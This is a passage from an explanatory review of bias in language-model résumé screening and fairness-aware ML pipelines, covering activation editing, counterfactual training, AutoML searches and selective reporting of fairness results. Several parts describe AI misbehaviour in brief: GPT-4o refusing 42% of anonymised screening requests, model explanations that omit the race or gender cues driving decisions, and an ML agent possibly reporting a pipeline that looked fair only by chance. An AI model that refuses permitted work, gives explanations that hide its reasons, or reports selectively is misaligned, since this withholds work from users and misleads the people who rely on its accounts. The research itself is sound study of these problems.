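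Hoffstedde and colleagues did make that comparison, using 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format and five models. Without an instruction, the models scored candidates with women's names 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14, which was not a significant change. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for an explanation or adding a statement in favour of diversity did not consistently reduce gender gaps either.

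Karvonen and Marks also had commercial models give brief reasons before each decision. They report no measurable race gap in this setup, but their detailed results show GPT-4o favouring Black candidates by almost 4 points. Gaps of 5 to 8 points appeared when they prompted the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

None of the explanations mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, so an employer could not have found the problem by reading them. In one pair, the model rejected "Todd Baker", citing an outdated résumé format and a mainly military background, but accepted "Tamika Williams" with the same résumé and listed both points as minor concerns.

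### Removing names

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used software to remove the names, and the gender gap almost vanished. This was inevitable because the two versions differed only in the name. A practical problem was that GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name.

Real résumés contain other cues to race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and the smaller Gemma-3 favoured the Black colleges' alumni by almost 8 points on average. Race may not explain the whole gap, because the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways. Deleting every such detail would remove information that employers legitimately want.

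### Editing the model's internal activity

While a language model reads a résumé, each layer of the network represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers. Karvonen and Marks used this to remove the signal from the model instead of from the résumé:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people, and men and women, and averaged each group's activations at every layer.
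2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction. They divided each number in it by that number's standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers would not dominate, and rescaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b, as the neutral value.
4. When the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to the neutral value along u:

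v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the standard deviations are left out. If the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), their difference is (3, 4) and u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have values of 7 and 2 along u, so b is 4.5. An activation of (4, 7) has a value of 8 along u, so the edit subtracts 3.5 times u, which leaves (1.9, 4.2) and brings the value along u to 4.5. The edit gives every résumé the same value along u and keeps the differences between résumés in all directions perpendicular to u.

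The edit applies the same formula to everyone, so it needs no record of an applicant's race or gender. In this respect it is easier to use than separate cut-offs for each group. The table shows averages over the four anti-bias instructions, with gaps in percentage points. A positive gap favours Black candidates.

| | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B | Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
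| **Race gap** | | | | |
| Simple prompt | 1.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Meta details | 11.6 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Meta details, after edit | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Candidates accepted with Meta details, before → after edit** | | | | |
| White | 34% → 33% | 48% → 67% | 81% → 86% | 79% → 80% |
| Black | 46% → 33% | 59% → 67% | 85% → 87% | 81% → 79% |
| **Score on a general knowledge test, before → after edit** | 79.9% → 79.8% | 73.2% → 69.5% | 77.3% → 76.2% | 75.7% → 75.2% |

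The edit cut the average race gap to less than one point in every model and reduced the largest average gender gap from 6.8 points to 2.4. It also worked when the applicant's college was the only clue to race, although in that case the smaller Gemma-3 favoured alumni of the mostly white universities by about 2 points.

The averages slightly overstate the improvement, because after the edit the gaps under different instructions sometimes ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. Under one instruction, the smaller Gemma-3's gender gap grew from 3.6 points to 5.4. This part of the study used only 111 résumés, so chance may explain some of that increase.

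The gap closed in different ways. Mistral accepted far fewer Black candidates and about as many white ones as before, which resembles levelling down. The smaller Gemma-3 accepted many more candidates from both groups, so an employer with a fixed number of interviews would need another way to choose among them.

The general knowledge test, MMLU, asks multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Scores fell by at most 1.1 points for three models but by 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3. However, a model can answer such questions well and still be bad at judging applicants. Karvonen and Marks had no record of which candidates were suitable, so they could not measure any loss of accuracy in judging applicants, which is the loss that matters most to an employer.

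*DSO* (2025) reports both bias and task accuracy for a different internal edit to models that read images as well as text. On a hiring task, the edit halved a measure of gender bias, from 35.2% to 17.6% in one model and from 28.0% to 14.0% in another. Accuracy on unambiguous cases fell by 3.0 and 2.1 points. Changing the prompt reduced the bias by less than one point in both models.

Follow-up work suggests that the gaps depend heavily on the test. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. But equal decisions in one test don't prove that a model has stopped using race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model's credit decisions looked equal across groups, yet adding the difference between its internal representations of racial groups to its activations could still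 reverse those decisions.

### What further training does

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using real job postings and a short prompt without anti-bias instructions. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured white candidates. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

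This reversal may come from changes in the training that follows pre-training. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after that training. They invented candidates for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's race, gender and any disability. Across all the further-trained models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than identical white candidates, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than identical candidates without a disability.

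In the ten matched pairs, further training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. It also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235–352%, though they had hardly responded to qualifications before. Relative to qualifications, the race and gender effects therefore grew only moderately, and the disability penalty shrank.

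Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study whose developer had published all its training data. In the examples meant to teach safe behaviour, content supporting equal standing for disabled people was 34% rarer than similar content about gender and 40% rarer than content about race. This difference is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it by retraining the model on different examples.

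A developer, or an employer with access to the weights, could train a model to treat matched prompts alike. The simplest way is to add copies of the training examples with the gender swapped. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) warns that crude swaps can make a model's writing less fluent, and its method filters out ambiguous swaps.

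In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the language model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scoring model tended to score a reply higher when it was paired with the prompt it was written for, so ordinary training made the language model answer differently depending on the person's race or gender.

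To counter this, they reworded the replies written for a man to refer to a woman, then scored them under the woman's prompt alongside the replies written for her. They did the same in reverse. The new objective penalises the squared difference between the average scores of the two sets, so it compares the content of the replies rather than the prompt's effect on the scoring model.

The gap in yes-or-no decisions still grew, but more slowly than under ordinary training, and the general quality of replies was about as high. When the researchers also trained the model on questions where race or gender matters to the answer, the gap ended up as large as under ordinary training. They used a small model and did not train it for hiring, so an employer can't assume that further training would work better than an internal edit.

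### What paired résumés cannot show

A paired test shows whether a model treats identical applications from different groups alike, but not whether it selects similar shares of real applicants from each group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a model ignores their names and accepts everyone except those who have taken a year off work. If 10 of the men and 40 of the women have done so, the model accepts 90% of the men and 60% of the women, but a paired test would find no gap.

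US discrimination law also covers such differences in outcomes. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The result of a paired test also depends on how the prompt signals race or gender and on what it asks the model to judge. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives one small model a race bias score of 0.24 on an admissions task when only names signalled race, and 3.18 when the prompt also stated it. The question matters too, since a model can favour women for interviews but men for pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and all five gave the male versions higher estimates,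 by 1.0–2.8% on average. Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions also used terms like "technical" where the female ones used terms like "understanding".

A paired test does not show whether the model finds the best candidates. A model that rejects everyone would pass, and so would one that judges people by the length of their résumés. To measure accuracy, researchers need applications with known outcomes or reliable ratings. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a study with links to a hiring-software vendor, used such data to compare general language models with a model built for hiring. The specialised model had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best general one. An employer that compares only prompts and edits for a general model could miss a larger gain in accuracy from using a different kind of model.

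## Searching the whole pipeline automatically

Each method so far changes one or two steps of the pipeline, and a person decides which. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software tries many complete pipelines and keeps the one with the best score, so it can combine changes at several intervention points. But it tests so many pipelines that some will look fair only by luck.

### How the software builds and scores a pipeline

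The developer supplies the data, the target and a list of options for each step, such as four ways to fill in missing values and six types of model. A complete pipeline uses one option for each step. The software trains each pipeline it tries on part of the data and scores it on validation data, records held back for comparing candidates. Even short lists of options give too many combinations to train them all, so the software uses the scores so far to choose what to try next.

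Suppose a search has produced these five pipelines for the bank.

| Pipeline | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 20 points |
| 2 | 83% | 11 points |
| 3 | 81% | 9 points |
| 4 | 80% | 12 points |
| 5 | 78% | 3 points |

A search that ignores fairness picks pipeline 1. If the developer limits the gap to 10 points, the search picks pipeline 3, the more accurate of the two that qualify. It rejects pipeline 2, which is two points more accurate than pipeline 3 but exceeds the limit by one point.

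The developer can instead combine both aims in one score, such as 0.8 × error + 0.2 × gap, where lower is better. Pipeline 2 then has the best score, 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 11 = 15.8. These weights make one point of accuracy worth four points of the gap, a trade-off the bank may not have chosen deliberately.

If fairness is a separate aim, the search returns a set of best compromises, called a Pareto front. This set leaves out only pipeline 4, because pipelines 2 and 3 are both fairer and more accurate than it is. The bank can then see that moving from pipeline 1 to 2 lowers accuracy by one point and narrows the gap by nine, while moving from 3 to 5 lowers accuracy by three points and narrows the gap by six.

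### An evolutionary search over records, features and models

Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, used a single weighted score. Their software chooses which training records and features to keep, how to transform the data, and which model to train with which settings. It searches by imitating evolution:

1. It starts with a population of 25 pipelines and scores each one on a quarter of the training data.
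2. It repeatedly draws three pipelines and keeps the best of them as a parent.
3. It mixes the choices of two parents, and sometimes changes a choice at random, to make new pipelines.
4. It carries the best pipeline over unchanged and repeats the process until 30 minutes have passed.

The score to minimise is

0.8 × performance error + 0.2 × unfairness

The performance error is the average of (1 − MCC)/2 and 1 − the true-positive rate. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely predictions match outcomes and is 1 for a perfect model. Simões and Correia included the true-positive rate because a model can otherwise look fair by predicting "no" for everyone.

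The software measures unfairness as the average of the selection-rate gap, the equalised-odds gap (the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates) and ABROCA (the area between the groups' ROC curves). It compares groups defined by every combination of the protected attributes, such as age, race and sex together, and takes the largest difference.

They compared this search with an otherwise identical one that minimised only the performance error. Each search produced 150 final pipelines per dataset, from thirty runs with five test sets each. The table shows average results on test data for the ordinary search, then for the fairness-aware one.

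| | Adult census | Credit-card default | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.49 → 0.34 | 0.41 → 0.29 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.68 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| ABROCA | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| MCC | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.32 | 0.50 → 0.44 |
| True-positive rate | 64% → 61% | 37% → 26% | 48% → 39% |
| Combined score (lower is better) | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

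Simões and Correia report that, on average, fairness improved by 14.5%, predictive power fell by 9.4%, and the pipelines used 35.7% less data. These are relative changes, averaged over several measures. However, the changes they list for each dataset average to a 10.5% improvement in fairness and an 11.5% loss of predictive power, so the trade-off was probably worse than the reported averages. Almost nothing changed on the Adult data, while on the credit-card data the gaps between groups shrank substantially but the model found far fewer of the people who would default. A model that flags fewer people in every group tends to have smaller gaps, so some of this improvement may be levelling down.

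The last row of the table follows from the others because the combined score is a weighted sum. On all three datasets, the fairness-aware search got a worse combined score than the search that ignored fairness, even though it was minimising that score. The most likely explanation is that it picked pipelines whose gaps happened to be small on the validation data. Some combinations of attributes contain very few people, so the search could easily find a pipeline that did well by chance. Thirty minutes may also have been too short for the harder search.

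### Which steps produced the gains

Simões and Correia did not rerun the search with one step switched off, so the experiment can't show how much each step contributed, though the final pipelines offer hints. Compared with the ordinary search, more pipelines dropped training records, alone or together with features, while about the same number dropped only features. On average, the pipelines used 34.6% fewer records and 14.8% fewer features. They also used fewer large ensembles, which combine many models, and more simple models such as logistic regression.

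Record selection and the type of model therefore probably contributed on the credit-card and bank data. Record selection left the smallest groups' shares of the training data almost unchanged, so rebalancing the groups does not explain how it would help. None of the measured improvement can be credited with confidence to a step beyond feature selection and tuning. *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs* (2024) proposes a narrower test that would compare pipelines chosen only for their data preparation with specialised pre-processing methods.

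### Adding rules, language models and ensembles

*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) treats fairness as a separate aim and lets users restrict the search with rules. For example, a user can require a fairness step before all other preparation, or forbid a step that would be unlawful. The software first identifies which pipelines break which rules and which rules contradict each other, then searches the remaining pipelines. After each round, it looks for steps that keep appearing in good or bad pipelines and proposes new rules for people to accept or reject.

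In one-hour searches on the Adult and COMPAS data, combining rules from earlier research and discussion with rules learned during the search gave the best sets of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. On the German credit data, all versions did about equally well. There, the software also proposed forbidding some combinations of steps to improve fairness and requiring the same combinations to improve accuracy, so a person still had to choose. Giovanelli and colleagues measure how much of the range of possible accuracy and fairness scores each set covers, which shows that the rules helped the search but not how much any fairness gap shrank.

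*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set a limit on the fairness gap between groups. A language model examines the dataset and suggests the protected attributes, the target, how to fill in missing values and which fairness method to use. The user can overrule these suggestions. The software then tunes the model being developed to bring the gap close to the limit.

All 40 published results on income and bar-exam data met the fairness limit of 0.05, within a tolerance of 0.01. With constrained training, accuracy on the income data was about 84% under the selection-rate limit and 85% under equalised odds, whichever of five language models set up the training. With adversarial training, one language model's setup was only 73% accurate on the bar-exam data, compared with about 90% for the other four. Dai and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an unconstrained model,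 so readers cannot calculate how much the limit reduced accuracy.

Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles* (2023), asked whether combining models makes fairness methods more dependable. They tested eight fairness methods with four kinds of ensemble on 13 datasets. The table shows some of the results for methods built into training, rescaled so that higher is better for fairness and F1 scores and lower is better for instability, which is how much fairness varied when they divided the data differently.

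| | Fairness | Instability of fairness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no fairness method | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Single fair model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Fair models, bagging | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Fair models, boosting | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Fair models, voting | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The fairness methods roughly doubled the fairness score, but the result depended heavily on which records were in the test data. Bagging, which trains copies of a model on different random samples and combines their predictions, reduced fairness slightly but made predictions better and results more stable. Boosting, which trains models in sequence so that each focuses on the earlier ones' mistakes, kept the full fairness gain. Voting among different types of model eliminated it.

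Feffer and colleagues turned their results into a chart that recommends a combination based on the size of the dataset, how unfair it is, and what the developer cares about most. The chart rarely recommended the same pipeline that an automated search of up to 20 hours found, but its choices often performed about as well. It is less reliable for unfamiliar data. When the researchers rebuilt it without the German credit dataset, all three of its fairness recommendations for data of that kind changed.

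### How the least fair model can win

As with retrained models, choosing the best of many pipelines favours lucky results. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) names this problem after "p-hacking", in which researchers repeat an analysis until chance gives them a significant result. A company can do the same with fairness tests, deliberately or not.

They trained four types of model to reduce the selection-rate gap between men and women, using Boston mortgage records and the German credit data. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The table compares the average gap, in percentage points, with the gap on the one division where logistic regression looked best.

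| | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, one division | German credit, average | German credit, one division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average in both datasets, and on the mortgage data its gap was about twice as large as the other models'. But a developer who saw only the one division would have chosen it as the fairest.

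Simões and Correia's results show the same effect. Besides the averages, they report the best of the five pipelines from each run. For the search that ignored fairness, this selection alone lowered the gap on the credit-card data from 0.49 to 0.32. Adding fairness to the score lowered the average to 0.34.

### One model, 28 fairness scores

A company can also change the test instead of the model. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) studied both possibilities with a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a set of reasonable choices and reports all the results. The task was to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Combining the options for nine decisions gave 61,440 pipelines. The decisions included which features to drop, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use and where to set the cut-off.

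Across these pipelines, the equalised-odds gap between racial groups ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible. Most pipelines had similar F1 scores, and fairness was only weakly related to performance (correlations of 0.15 with F1 and 0.19 with accuracy). However, the causes of the variation in fairness suggest there is less opportunity to find a fairer model without losing performance than it might seem. How the researchers divided the data into training and test sets explained 38% of the variation. The combined effect of that division and the cut-off explained another 31%, and the cut-off alone explained 8%. No other single decision or combination explained as much as 1%.

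Splitting the data differently can affect training, but it also changes how many people from small groups are in the test set. One group made up only 0.01% of the data. Much of the apparent variation in fairness is therefore probably measurement error, and choosing a pipeline based on that error would not make the model fairer.

Simson and colleagues then tested each finished model in 28 ways. They compared either all racial groups with one another or white people with everyone else, sometimes left out small groups, and sometimes tested only part of the population, such as people in San Francisco. For 94.5% of the models, the largest and smallest gaps differed by at least 0.9. One model had a gap of 0.64 on the full test and zero on another, even though its predictions were the same.

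These scores all used the same fairness measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the related practice of reporting whichever measures look good and suppressing the rest. Its best-known example is how Northpointe defended its COMPAS score after journalists reported in 2016 that the score was biased against Black defendants.

### Guarding against luck

As with retrained models, the first safeguard is to test the chosen pipeline on fresh data. In Simões and Correia's study, testing on separate data revealed that the fairness-aware search fell short. If a developer goes back to the search after seeing the result and tests again on the same data, the test data become another validation set.

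The result of a single test can still be due to luck, so Black, Gillis and Hall recommend repeating the test on different splits of the data and reporting a margin of error for fairness, as developers already do for accuracy. With an automated search, the developer needs to repeat the whole search for each split, because otherwise records that influenced the choice can end up in the test data.

Splitting the data repeatedly does not protect against a change in who applies. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained logistic regression in one part of Boston and tested it in another, the gap between men and women rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. They suggest that regulators test models on hidden data and replace it regularly so that companies can't tune their models to it.

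Developers can address selective disclosure by reporting every pipeline and fairness test they run, including those they abandon, and by stating in advance which groups and measures they will use. This need not take much computation. Simson and colleagues found that they could identify the most influential decisions almost as well from a random 1% of their pipelines, about 614, as from the full set. Testing one finished model in 28 ways takes very little computation, so an auditor could reasonably ask for that even when retraining would take too much.

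US courts have usually required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is unlikely to be due to chance. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that companies claiming their models are fair should meet a comparable standard. This is reasonable because the company chooses which results to publish.

### Searching blindly or finding the cause

An automated search takes the target and the dataset as given, so it could not have revealed, for example, that cost was the wrong target for the hospital's risk score.

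People have to look for such causes themselves, which is also difficult. In the classroom exercise that Black, Naidu and colleagues describe, small teams of students had 30 minutes to define what a model predicts, name a harm, suggest where it came from and propose a remedy.

The teams had trouble from the start. Some members of the team studying organ transplants wanted to predict who *should* receive an organ, and others who *would*. The housing team named "price discrepancies" as the harm without saying who suffered from them. The lending team blamed the developers' biases, which did not identify a step that anyone could change. Several teams proposed human oversight without considering what would happen if people made the final decision.

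The students had chosen an elective on the ethics of machine learning, so they were probably more interested in these problems than most developers. But they had no model or data to examine, and there was no comparison group. The study shows that people struggle to guess the cause of a harm from a description. Engineers who can change a step and measure the result may do better.

Black, Naidu and colleagues offer "pipeline cards", lists of questions about each step of the pipeline. One question is whether the method for linking records works equally well for everyone, since a change of surname after marriage can make women's records harder to match. Unlike automated searches, the cards cover the target and data collection, but the researchers do not test whether people who use them find more causes of unfairness.

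Checking one step at a time can also mislead, because the effect of one choice can depend on another. In the multiverse study, selecting the top 10% of scores gave the least fair models when the researchers balanced the training and test sets by outcome, but the fairest on average when they split the data any other way. Black, Naidu and colleagues cite a similar case, in which collecting more data to correct an unrepresentative sample made models less fair because the labels were biased. Automatically testing a small random sample of complete pipelines can reveal such interactions, and people can then investigate the few decisions that matter.

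Newer tools automate parts of the diagnosis. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) presents software that estimates how a protected attribute affects the outcome through different causal routes, and uses a language model to explain the results to non-experts. Organisational problems can still make it hard to act on such results. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), practitioners who build recommendation systems at large technology companies described both technical obstacles and difficulties working with other teams.

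AI agents can now write and improve entire pipelines, which lets doctors and other experts build models without knowing how to program. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) points out that MLE-bench, a benchmark for such agents based on prediction competitions, does not check whether their pipelines meet legal requirements. The paper tests two agents on classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, fairly across skin tones. People tend to trust machine-generated work too much, and a doctor who cannot read the code is unlikely to notice that an agent tried many pipelines and reported one that scored well by chance. The agent's developer could reduce that risk by denying the agent access to the test data and logging every pipeline it trains.
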